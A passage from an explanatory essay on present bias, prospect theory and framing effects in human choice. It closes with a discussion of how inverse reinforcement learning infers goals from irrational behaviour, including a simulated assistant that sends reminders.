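The main analysis covers 80 participants. On average they assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead, and 24.1 when week 2 had arrived. The estimated β for these choices was 0.89. Participants also divided cash payments between dates, and received the immediate payments in the laboratory. For money, β was 0.97, which is close to consistency. Present bias over work was almost uncorrelated with present bias over money (correlation −0.05), so a single β per person would not have described both.

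The economist Yoram Halevy suspects that the experiment's design caused some of the inconsistency in choices about work. Participants made their first choices in the laboratory and their second ones online, and the random draw that decided which choice counted was nine times as likely to pick from the second set. He notes that when Augenblick and colleagues removed that imbalance in a replication, the shift between first and second choices was statistically significant only at high exchange rates.

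Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which people divided rewards between dates, as they did at Berkeley. Participants were also present-biased on average, but the estimates varied a great deal. The largest source of variation was whether the reward was money, although this mattered less once Imai and colleagues corrected for a modest tendency to report results that favour present bias. Among the money studies, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the "immediate" payment. *How Soon is Now?* likewise raises the possibility that small delays before the first payment have hidden present bias over money, but such delays cannot be the whole explanation, because the Berkeley participants received their cash on the spot.

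### Paying to have fewer options

Someone who expects to follow her own plans has no reason to give up options, so demand for commitment is evidence that people expect to change their minds. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that restricted access to their savings, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to do so than other women. This link is better evidence than the take-up rate, because people might want a locked account for other reasons, such as having an excuse to refuse relatives who ask for money.

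The Berkeley experiment found a similar link. In week 4, participants chose whether the random draw would favour their advance decisions or those they made when the work was due. When it was free to commit to their advance decisions, 59% did so. Two weeks earlier, those people had cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks when they reconsidered, compared with 0.9 for the others. But when commitment cost 25 cents, 91% preferred flexibility. Augenblick and colleagues caution that their method may not have suited such small price differences.

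Few people chose to commit themselves in other studies either. Halevy cites studies in which 35% of workers accepted a pay scheme that committed them to work harder and 11% of smokers accepted a savings contract meant to help them quit. People may underestimate how much they will need commitment. Gibson reports an effort experiment whose results rule out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency. The results are consistent with optimism, which would also explain why so few people commit. Strotz argued that people keep their options open because they are unsure what they will want or what opportunities will arise. Low take-up is therefore weak evidence against present bias.

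### Why one day's answers cannot prove inconsistency

Thaler's respondents answered all his questions at one sitting. None of them changed a plan, because no time passed. To infer that they would have done so requires a further assumption, which Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, makes explicit by separating three properties:

- Stationarity: on a given day, adding the same delay to both rewards does not change which one the person prefers.
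- Time invariance: she ranks "now or in a week" the same way whenever someone asks.
- Time consistency: her ranking of two payments on fixed dates does not change as the dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person today prefers $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. If she is stationary, she also prefers $105 in a week to $100 now. If she is time-invariant too, she will still have that preference in four weeks, so she will stick to her original choice. An experiment run on a single day tests only stationarity, so a hyperbolic discount curve from it implies inconsistency only if the person is also time-invariant.

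Halevy tested all three with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who were easy to reach again because they attended weekly tutorials. The students chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, then between the same sums in four and five weeks. Four weeks later, when the earlier payment had become immediate, they made the second set of choices again. The results for the 117 students in his main analysis were as follows.

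| First-day answers | Kept to their choice four weeks later | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Same patience at both delays | 41 | 25 |
| Different patience at the two delays | 15 | 36 |

A researcher with only the first day's answers would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. Fifteen of them looked inconsistent on the first day but kept to their choices, and 25 looked consistent but later changed them. Only three students showed the textbook pattern, in which a person is less patient about immediate money on the first day and equally impatient when the later dates arrive.

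Some of the changes were probably noise, since a student could count as inconsistent for moving by a single dollar. If one-dollar differences are ignored, the share of consistent students rises from 48% to 60%. The changes also showed no clear direction. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient, which is not statistically distinguishable from half. Eighteen of those 37 had taken every immediate payment on at least one list that offered immediate payments, and Halevy suggests that such students were short of cash. Someone whose rent is unexpectedly due may now choose $100 immediately when she would not have a month ago, even if she has no present bias.

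### Rewards that might never arrive

Uncertainty can also produce a hyperbolic curve. Suppose there is a constant daily risk h that a promised reward will fall through. The chance that it is still available after D days is e^(−hD), so a person who knows h and cares only about this risk discounts exponentially. If she does not know h, she has to average over the possibilities. In a model that the biologist Peter Sozou published in 1998, she thinks small risks more likely than large ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Her average is then

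∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−h/k) · e^(−hD) dh = 1 / (1 + kD)

which is exactly the hyperbolic function. With k = 0.03 she makes the same two choices on the first day as the person in the worked example. But if both payments are still on offer after 60 days, she has learned that the risk is probably low. She now puts the chance that the $60 survives another 10 days at 2.8/3.1, or about 90%. The $60 is therefore worth about $54 to her, and she waits for it as planned. Her curve is hyperbolic, but she is time-consistent.

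Halevy suggests that a student might distrust the experimenter at first but expect to be willing to wait another week once the money proved available. Some of the 15 students who looked inconsistent on the first day but kept to their choices may have reasoned this way.

People may also be drawn to certainty itself, as in the Allais problem. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80% chance of arriving. When the early payment had a 50% chance and the later one a 40% chance, people appeared more patient. The ratio between the chances is the same in both cases, so an expected-utility maximiser would not have changed her allocation. Since an immediate reward is usually also certain, researchers can easily mistake the attraction of certainty for present bias.

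But uncertainty does not account for all present bias. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days before the work or just before it began. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the decision was certain. If that holds generally, experiments that draw one decision at random from many, as the Berkeley one did, may underestimate present bias over work.

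### Mistakes in a difficult calculation

People may also produce hyperbolic curves because discounting is hard to do. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this with problems that involve no delay. Participants valued $50 that would shrink by 4% twelve times and then be paid immediately, instead of $50 paid in 12 months. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and impatience should not affect it. Participants nevertheless undervalued amounts that shrank a few times and overvalued amounts that shrank many times. The decline in their apparent impatience was 86% as strong as in ordinary questions about delayed money. Fitting the beta-delta model to the shrinking problems gave β = 0.85.

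Individuals tended to give similar answers to the two kinds of problem (the correlation was 0.34). In further experiments, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their answers and repeated some questions. When people expressed no doubt and repeated their answer exactly, their impatience declined with delay only a tenth as much as it did in the other decisions. The curves became more hyperbolic when the experimenters wrote dates or payments as arithmetic expressions and imposed a 25-second limit.

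This is strong evidence that much of the curve in studies like Thaler's comes from error, but error does not explain all present bias. When Enke and colleagues moved both payment dates several months into the future, keeping the gap between them the same, annual impatience fell by about four percentage points. The equivalent change in the shrinking problems had the opposite effect, so arithmetic mistakes probably did not cause the fall. They probably did not cause the shift at Berkeley either, since the gap between the two work dates there was always one week. But Enke and colleagues' participants made these choices at one sitting. By Halevy's definitions, the choices show a failure of stationarity, but they do not show whether those people would have changed their plans.

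### A utility function for each moment

The best evidence for real inconsistency is therefore the Berkeley work experiment and the demand for commitment. Both effects are moderate and vary a lot between people. Many of Halevy's students kept to their choices, and a single fixed utility function may describe them well enough, at least for small sums over a few weeks.

People who reverse their plans can still fit a weaker form of the utility model, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply only to a single moment. A present-biased person can satisfy the axioms every day, but with a utility function that ranks some of the same plans differently from one day to the next. Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared her to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes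 over. Each new head gives different weights to the remaining brothers, so he may undo his predecessor's arrangements. The predecessor, knowing this, may set up a trust that his successor cannot break.

A series of functions can still predict behaviour, because β and δ may stay the same as the date changes. But an observer also has to know what the person expects her later self to want, and whether she can bind that self to the plan. The naive, sophisticated and resolute gym-goers have identical utilities and discount functions, yet the naive one wastes her money, the sophisticated one goes home and the resolute one exercises.

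## Human choices that depend on a reference point

Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins them $110 on heads and costs them $100 on tails, although it is worth $5 on average. Discounting cannot explain the refusal, because they would learn the result at once. The traditional explanation is that people maximise expected utility over wealth, and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. This has absurd implications for larger bets, because the utility function would have to curve very sharply for a gain of $110 to matter less than a loss of $100.

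### What refusing a small bet implies

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, works out these implications. If a person with utility function U refuses the toss at wealth W, then

U(W + 110) − U(W) ≤ U(W) − U(W − 100)

The $110 just above W is worth no more to her than the $100 just below it, so a dollar in the upper range is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as one in the lower range. Because dollars never become more valuable as she gets richer, the dollar at W + 110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at W − 100, which is $210 lower. If she refuses the toss at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least one eleventh with each further $210. Once she is $10,500 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1% of what it is worth to her now.

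If her next dollar is worth 1 unit of utility, her next 210 dollars are worth at most 210 units, the 210 after those at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The total never exceeds 2,310 units. Losing $2,310 would cost her more than that, because the dollars she already has are worth more to her than the next one. She would therefore refuse to risk $2,310 on a coin toss, however large the prize. Rabin's theorem uses a tighter calculation, which lowers this figure to $1,000.

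Hardly anyone who turns down the first toss would turn down an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $1,000. Rabin shows that the problem arises even if people refuse the small toss only below some level of wealth. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000, and assume only that dollars do not become more valuable to her above that level. At $340,000 she would refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Rich people also refuse small bets. Collins's *Anomalies in expected utility theory* describes a survey in which 71% of a bank's private-wealth clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a modest bet of this kind.

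Rabin also discusses a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who refused a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. If he would refuse this bet across a wide enough range of wealth, expected utility theory implies that he should also refuse 100 such bets taken together. Yet the 100 bets would win him $5,000 on average, with only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

### Prospect theory

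In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a different account, called prospect theory, in which a person chooses in two stages. She first frames the problem, which includes settling on a reference point, the level from which she counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. The reference point is often what she has now. She then values the gains and losses rather than her final wealth.

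Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed formulas for the second stage and estimated them from the choices of 25 graduate students. With their median estimates, the value of a change of x dollars is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

An exponent below 1 means people become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. This makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The multiplier of 2.25, usually written λ, measures loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains.

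In the coin toss, winning $110 is worth 62.6 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. With equal weights, the toss is worth ½ × 62.6 − ½ × 129.5 = −33.4. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. Unlike the explanation based on wealth, this one has reasonable implications for large bets. The same person would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above about $2,500. She would also accept Samuelson's 100 bets if she considered them together, because she would almost never lose money on the combined bet. Rabin notes that people often assess bets one at a time, in which case they might refuse all 100.

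Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The formula for turning a probability p into a weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where the median estimate of γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 99% chance gets 0.91. People therefore give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. The value of a bet with one possible gain and one possible loss is the sum of each value times its weight. For the coin toss this comes to −32.5, so the person still refuses.

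When a bet has several possible gains, the 1992 version sets the weight of each prize to w(chance of winning at least that much) minus w(chance of winning more). This fixes a problem in the 1979 version, which weighted each probability separately and could favour one lottery over another that was at least as good at every level of winnings.

The students' choices revealed the sure amount that each gamble was worth to them. The median answers included these:

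| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 | $78 |
| Losing $100 | −$8 | −$84 |

The average payouts are $5 and $95 for the gains, and −$5 and −$95 for the losses. The students therefore took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided risk when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this fourfold pattern across the experiment.

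The formulas are only a rough summary, however. The median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the formulas give about $274 when the median parameter estimates are used.

Later estimates of loss aversion are mostly lower than 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports lower estimates from two earlier reviews. A review of 33 studies of brand choice put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and a review of 17 studies of gambles put it at 1.31. These differences affect predictions of how large a gain people will demand, but all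 of these estimates imply that people will refuse the coin toss, since with equal weights and the same exponent, any λ above about 1.09 is enough.

### Expectations as the reference point

Loss aversion conflicts with the assumption that utility depends only on final states, such as total wealth. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require that assumption, so some economists argue that loss aversion is compatible with expected utility theory. Others reply that defining utility over gains and losses means adopting the central idea of prospect theory. Either way, the utility function makes no predictions until someone specifies the reference point, and an observer who could choose that point after seeing the behaviour could explain almost anything.

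Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, offer a rule for finding it. In their model, the reference point is what the person recently expected to happen, and her expectations have to be rational, meaning that they fit what she will actually choose. Her utility has two parts:

u(x | r) = m(x) + μ(m(x) − m(r))

Here x is what she gets, r is what she expected, m is ordinary consumption utility and μ is the extra pleasure or pain from a gain or loss. The model calculates μ separately for each kind of good, including money, and averages over the possibilities if she was unsure what to expect.

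For example, a shopper values a pair of shoes at $60. Each dollar's worth of unexpected gain adds 1 unit of utility, and each dollar's worth of unexpected loss takes away 2. If she expected to go home without the shoes, buying them at price P gives her 60 − P in consumption utility, plus 60 for gaining the shoes and minus 2P for losing the money. The total is 120 − 3P, so she buys only if the price is below $40. If she expected to buy the shoes, going home without them gives her P − 120, because she gains P by keeping her money and loses 120 by not getting the shoes. Buying them as expected gives her only the consumption utility of 60 − P, so she buys at any price below $90. Kőszegi and Rabin show more generally that people will pay more for a good if they thought they were more likely to buy it.

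At a price between $40 and $90, she will carry out whichever plan she expects to follow. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. If she can choose the better plan in advance, she compares 60 − P with 0 and buys whenever the price is below $60, as she would without μ. This illustrates their result that choices maximise ordinary consumption utility when there is no uncertainty. When outcomes are uncertain, some disappointment may be unavoidable, and loss aversion affects what people choose.

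This is the best-known attempt to reconcile loss aversion with a utility model. The functions m and μ can stay the same for life even though the shopper's limit moves from $40 to $90. Because her expectations must be rational, an observer also can't choose whichever reference point fits her choices. However, observing the shopper's options and purchases is no longer enough to predict what she will do, because two shoppers with identical utilities may act differently if they arrived with different expectations.

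### Allais and the attraction of certainty

The Allais choices violate a different part of the theory, the independence axiom. Many people take $2,400 for certain rather than accept a 1% risk of nothing for a chance of $2,500, yet they prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Defining utility over gains and losses does not explain these preferences, because every outcome in both problems is a gain or nothing.

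Decision weights do explain the pattern. If the value of $2,400 is set to 1, the value of $2,500 is 1.037. In the first problem, giving up the certain sum lowers the chance of winning at least $2,400 from 100% to 99%, which reduces the decision weight by 0.088. In return, the person gets a 33% chance of an extra $100, which is worth 0.334 × 0.037 = 0.012. The loss is larger than the gain, so she keeps the certain sum. In the second problem, choosing the larger prize lowers the chance of winning from 34% to 33%. This reduces the weight by only 0.005, and the extra $100 is still worth 0.012, so she chooses the larger prize.

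Professional experience with risk does not remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred $25,000 for certain to a bet that paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid in this last case, and 77% preferred the chance of $75,000. Independence requires the same preference in both problems, but 53% of the managers chose the certain sum in the first and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

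Someone who makes the Allais choices can still have a single, stable ranking of lotteries. With v and w fixed, prospect theory assigns every lottery a number, and she can always choose the lottery with the highest number, though that number is not a probability-weighted average of utilities. Some philosophers defend such preferences as rational. For example, *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) defends risk-weighted expected utility theory, which accommodates the Allais choices by letting people give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

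The original evidence for prospect theory came from small samples, but most of it has held up. Researchers later put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the pooled data, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions gave the same result as in 1979, although most of the effects were smaller. The weakest evidence was for the switch from caution about gains to risk-taking about losses. In 47% of cases, a respondent's pair of answers violated expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, and in 9% the violation went the other way. Careless answers alone should have produced a more even split.

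### Preferences or mistakes

The economist Ryan Oprea reported experiments in 2024 suggesting that much of this behaviour comes from the difficulty of valuing a lottery, rather than from attitudes to risk. According to the blog Data Colada, participants saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, ten contained $25 and the rest were empty. In the lottery, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In a riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50. If people value the mirror at more than $2.50, their attitude to risk cannot be the reason. Enke and colleagues used similar logic with their shrinking payments, which involved no delay.

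Participants valued mirrors and lotteries almost identically. In both cases, they overvalued small percentages, undervalued large ones and showed apparent loss aversion. If the same mistakes account for people's choices between real lotteries, people may have an ordinary utility function that they fail to apply correctly. Someone with the same preferences who calculated better would then behave as expected utility theory says.

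*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) attributes Oprea's result to confusion about the experiment. Three quarters of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their average payout but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Data Colada adds that 21% of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25.

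Confusion of this kind can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks an amount between $0 and $25 at random will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. A choice between two options avoids this problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split. George Wu, one of the critics, ran such an experiment. People took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones, and showed no such difference with mirrors. But only half of the participants chose the lottery with a 10% chance, so the results did not fit prospect theory perfectly either.

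In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea writes that it is "not quite right" to say his paper rejects prospect theory. He regards the theory as descriptive, and the open question is what it describes. In a longer response, he argues that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made. Both sides agree that measurement error can look like probability weighting and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to this problem.

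The evidence favours the critics' view that mistakes do not explain everything. People who pass a comprehension test may also be unusually good at working out averages, which would explain why they price mirrors correctly. But if mistakes were the whole explanation, these people should also have priced lotteries close to their average payouts, and most did not. Mistakes may still exaggerate the curves that researchers estimate when they ask people to price each gamble.

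### When the description changes the choice

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that officials expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions, but the answers were very different:

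| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

In prospect theory, the wording moves the reference point. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses. If lives followed the same curve as money, saving 600 people would be worth only 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 would be worth less than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths would be only 1.43 times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths would be better than 400 for certain. Kőszegi and Rabin's rule does not explain the switch, because both groups have the same information about the disease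 and should rationally expect the same number of deaths.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a study of choices between lung cancer treatments. Respondents read either that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, or that 10 of 100 die, with matching figures for later years and for radiation therapy. The share who favoured radiation, which has no immediate deaths, was 18% with the survival figures and 44% with the mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients. The study is less open to the objection that the descriptions are not quite equivalent, which could be raised against "200 people will be saved" because it might mean at least 200.

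Framing can even lead people to choose a worse option. In another problem from 1981, 150 students made two decisions on the same page. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Yet 73% of the students picked the worse pair and only 3% picked the better one. When Tversky and Kahneman described the combined bets to 86 other people, all chose the better one.

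The 1986 paper ranks the principles behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to give up as standards of rational choice. Independence, which the paper calls cancellation, is the easiest to give up, and many theorists have rejected it. Transitivity comes next. The hardest are dominance, which forbids choosing an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none, and invariance, which requires that preferences stay the same when only the description of the options changes. Theorists took invariance for granted and had rarely listed it as an axiom.

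Violations of invariance are harder to reconcile with the utility model than loss aversion or the Allais choices. A loss-averse person can maximise a fixed function of gains and losses, and someone who makes the Allais choices can maximise a fixed function of lotteries. But if a person prefers the certain programme when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about lives lost, she has no single ranking of the two programmes for a utility function to represent. Anyone who controls the wording can influence which one she picks. Treating the wording as part of the outcome would only restate her choices, unless the observer could also predict how new descriptions would affect her. Prospect theory predicts what people choose once they have framed a problem, but not how they will frame it, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that no formal theory of framing existed.

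People would avoid these reversals if they converted every problem into a standard form before choosing, such as by always counting deaths. Tversky and Kahneman point out that vision does something similar, since a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. The students who chose the worse pair of bets had all the numbers they needed to combine the bets, but few did the addition before someone else did it for them.

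## Inferring goals from people who do not maximise

The students who picked the worse pair of bets in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment presumably did not want to be $10 poorer. But an observer who saw only their choices and assumed that people choose what they want would have to conclude that they did.

Inverse reinforcement learning always needs some assumption of this kind. Skalse and Abate call it a behavioural model, meaning a rule that specifies how someone with a given reward function would behave. The observer works backwards from the behaviour to the reward functions that could have produced it. In the Bayesian version,

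P(goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | goals) · P(goals)

The behavioural model gives P(actions | goals), and P(goals) is how plausible the goals seemed before the actions were observed. Most methods use the noisy choice rule, which treats every departure from maximising as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit. A model that assigns her a strong preference for smoking may predict very well when she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values.

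### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues use a small simulated town to show how such mistakes arise. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but ends up eating at a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and reaches the café. Another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to their starting point, in a different direction.

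They might do this if, for example, a doughnut is worth 10 when they eat it and −8 one step later, while the café is worth 4 at first and 8 one step later. Both women discount hyperbolically, giving anything D steps away a weight of 1/(1+D).

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop on the way (3 steps) | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Café by the short route (4 steps) | 2.1 | 4.7 |
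| Nearer doughnut shop (2 steps) | 1.3 | |
| Café by the long route (6 steps) | 1.6 | |

Alice is naive, so she heads for the café and changes her mind at the door. Beth is sophisticated and foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut worth only 0.9 to her now, so she takes the detour, which is worth 1.6.

An observer who assumes time-consistent maximisation will conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts, and must treat her walk past the turning to the nearer shop as a random error. The same observer can explain Beth's detour only by assuming that she likes walking. The detour is a commitment device, like the restricted savings accounts in the Philippines.

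Evans and colleagues wrote an algorithm that jointly considers whether an agent is naive, sophisticated or time-consistent and what its utilities, beliefs and level of noise might be. They gave it three episodes in which an agent chose doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The algorithm put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. Both figures are close to 50%, and because the agent was imaginary, it had no true preference to check the inference against. Agreement with human judges therefore shows only that the inference is intuitive.

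A single walk is even more ambiguous. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain one but gave them no background, false beliefs were a more popular explanation than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open. Beth might have been going to a noodle shop on her route and found it closed.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Evans and colleagues could make progress because they considered only a few kinds of irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that restriction. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). They assume the observer knows π perfectly and wants to work out p and R.

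Their first result is that every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless. Alice's behaviour is therefore compatible with all of these descriptions:

- she wants nothing, and follows her policy anyway;
- she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly;
- she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails every time;
- she wants to reach the café, and gives in to temptation.

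Cao and colleagues showed that varied observations can determine a person's reward function up to a constant, but this requires knowing how the person turns rewards into behaviour. Without that knowledge, watching Alice in more places does not help, and her assistant has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

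Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably single out the sensible description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both p and R. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits Alice's behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the first three descriptions. Those descriptions are therefore always close to the shortest possible. The sensible description also has a mirror image that takes only two extra minus signs to write, in which Alice wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives.

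Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and people disagree about this across cultures and even with themselves. This is the weakest part of their case, because a sensible description could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate a complicated person's behaviour, so simplicity could favour it. Even then, it would be only slightly shorter than its mirror image, and the difference would depend on the programming language, so simplicity would be a poor basis for deciding whether Alice likes or hates the café.

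People can infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that one such assumption is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This would rule out interpreting someone as systematically pursuing the opposite of what she wants, and would give more weight to choices she made after long thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as efficient in some ancestral environment assumes that people share evolution's goals.

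An observer can still predict behaviour despite this, since Armstrong and Mindermann's can already predict everything Alice does. The problem arises when someone wants to help her or to know what she would do if she stopped giving in to temptation.

### What a known discount function leaves open

Suppose the observer does know how a person discounts, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive or sophisticated. Skalse and Abate prove what her behaviour then reveals in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Under the noisy choice rule, her choices depend only on the differences between the values of the actions open to her in each state. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when their action values satisfy

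Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q(s, a) is the discounted value she expects from taking action a in state s, including what follows, and Φ(s) is any number that depends only on the state.

This ambiguity matters for advising a person, though not for predicting what she will do in the same environment. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter gives tomorrow half the weight of today and must choose between exercise and rest, which is worth 0. If exercise is worth −6 today and 10 tomorrow, she values it now at −6 + 5 = −1. If it is worth −1 today and 0 tomorrow, she also values it at −1. With β = 1, she will exercise 27% of the time in either case. An adviser who counts both days equally should recommend exercise in the first case, where the total is 4, and rest in the second, where it is −1. The adviser cannot learn which case applies by watching her make this choice, however often she makes it.

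Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in almost any environment of this kind if the person's weight on the next step differs from the one the adviser wants to use. In that case, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under the adviser's discounting. This can happen even if both discount exponentially, as long as one is more patient than the other. The problem is hard to avoid with people who reverse their plans, because an adviser who wants to help them stick to a plan cannot copy their discounting. Observing the person in other environments could help, for example by revealing what she would pay for the health benefit without the exercise.

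### When the wrong discount curve works better

Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, found a case in which a false model of people's discounting did better than an accurate one. They simulated an AI system that helps a person reach a goal, such as doing her physiotherapy, when a smaller reward is closer. At each step the AI can leave her alone or send a reminder that makes her temporarily more patient. The AI gains 1 if she reaches the goal, loses 1 if she settles for the smaller reward, and loses 0.1 for each reminder. The simulated people discount hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + kD).

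Moore and colleagues replaced this curve with an exponential one that multiplies the weight by 1/(1 + k) at every step. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and the exponential ones are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛. Both curves give the next step the same weight, but the exponential curve gives later steps less, which makes the person look more impatient than she is.

For example, suppose a distraction worth 0.4 is one step away and a goal worth 1 is three steps away. The person values them at 0.2 and 0.25, so she will go for the goal unaided. Under the exponential model, their values are 0.2 and 0.125, so the AI sends a reminder she does not need. Moore and colleagues prove that when the result of each move is certain and there are no rewards or costs along the way, the exponential model predicts the distraction whenever the hyperbolic person would choose it. In these cases, if the AI also assumes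 that reminders are as effective as possible, it always sends a reminder when she needs one.

In the experiments, the AI was given k but had to learn how the person's actions moved her. The exponential stand-in earned more reward than the hyperbolic model, even though the hyperbolic model estimated the person's values more accurately. With the hyperbolic model, the AI sometimes expected her to reach the goal unaided because of errors in what it had learned about her movements, so it didn't give reminders she needed. The stand-in's bias made the AI less vulnerable to such errors. When the AI did not have to learn the movements, it performed as well with the hyperbolic model as an AI with perfect information.

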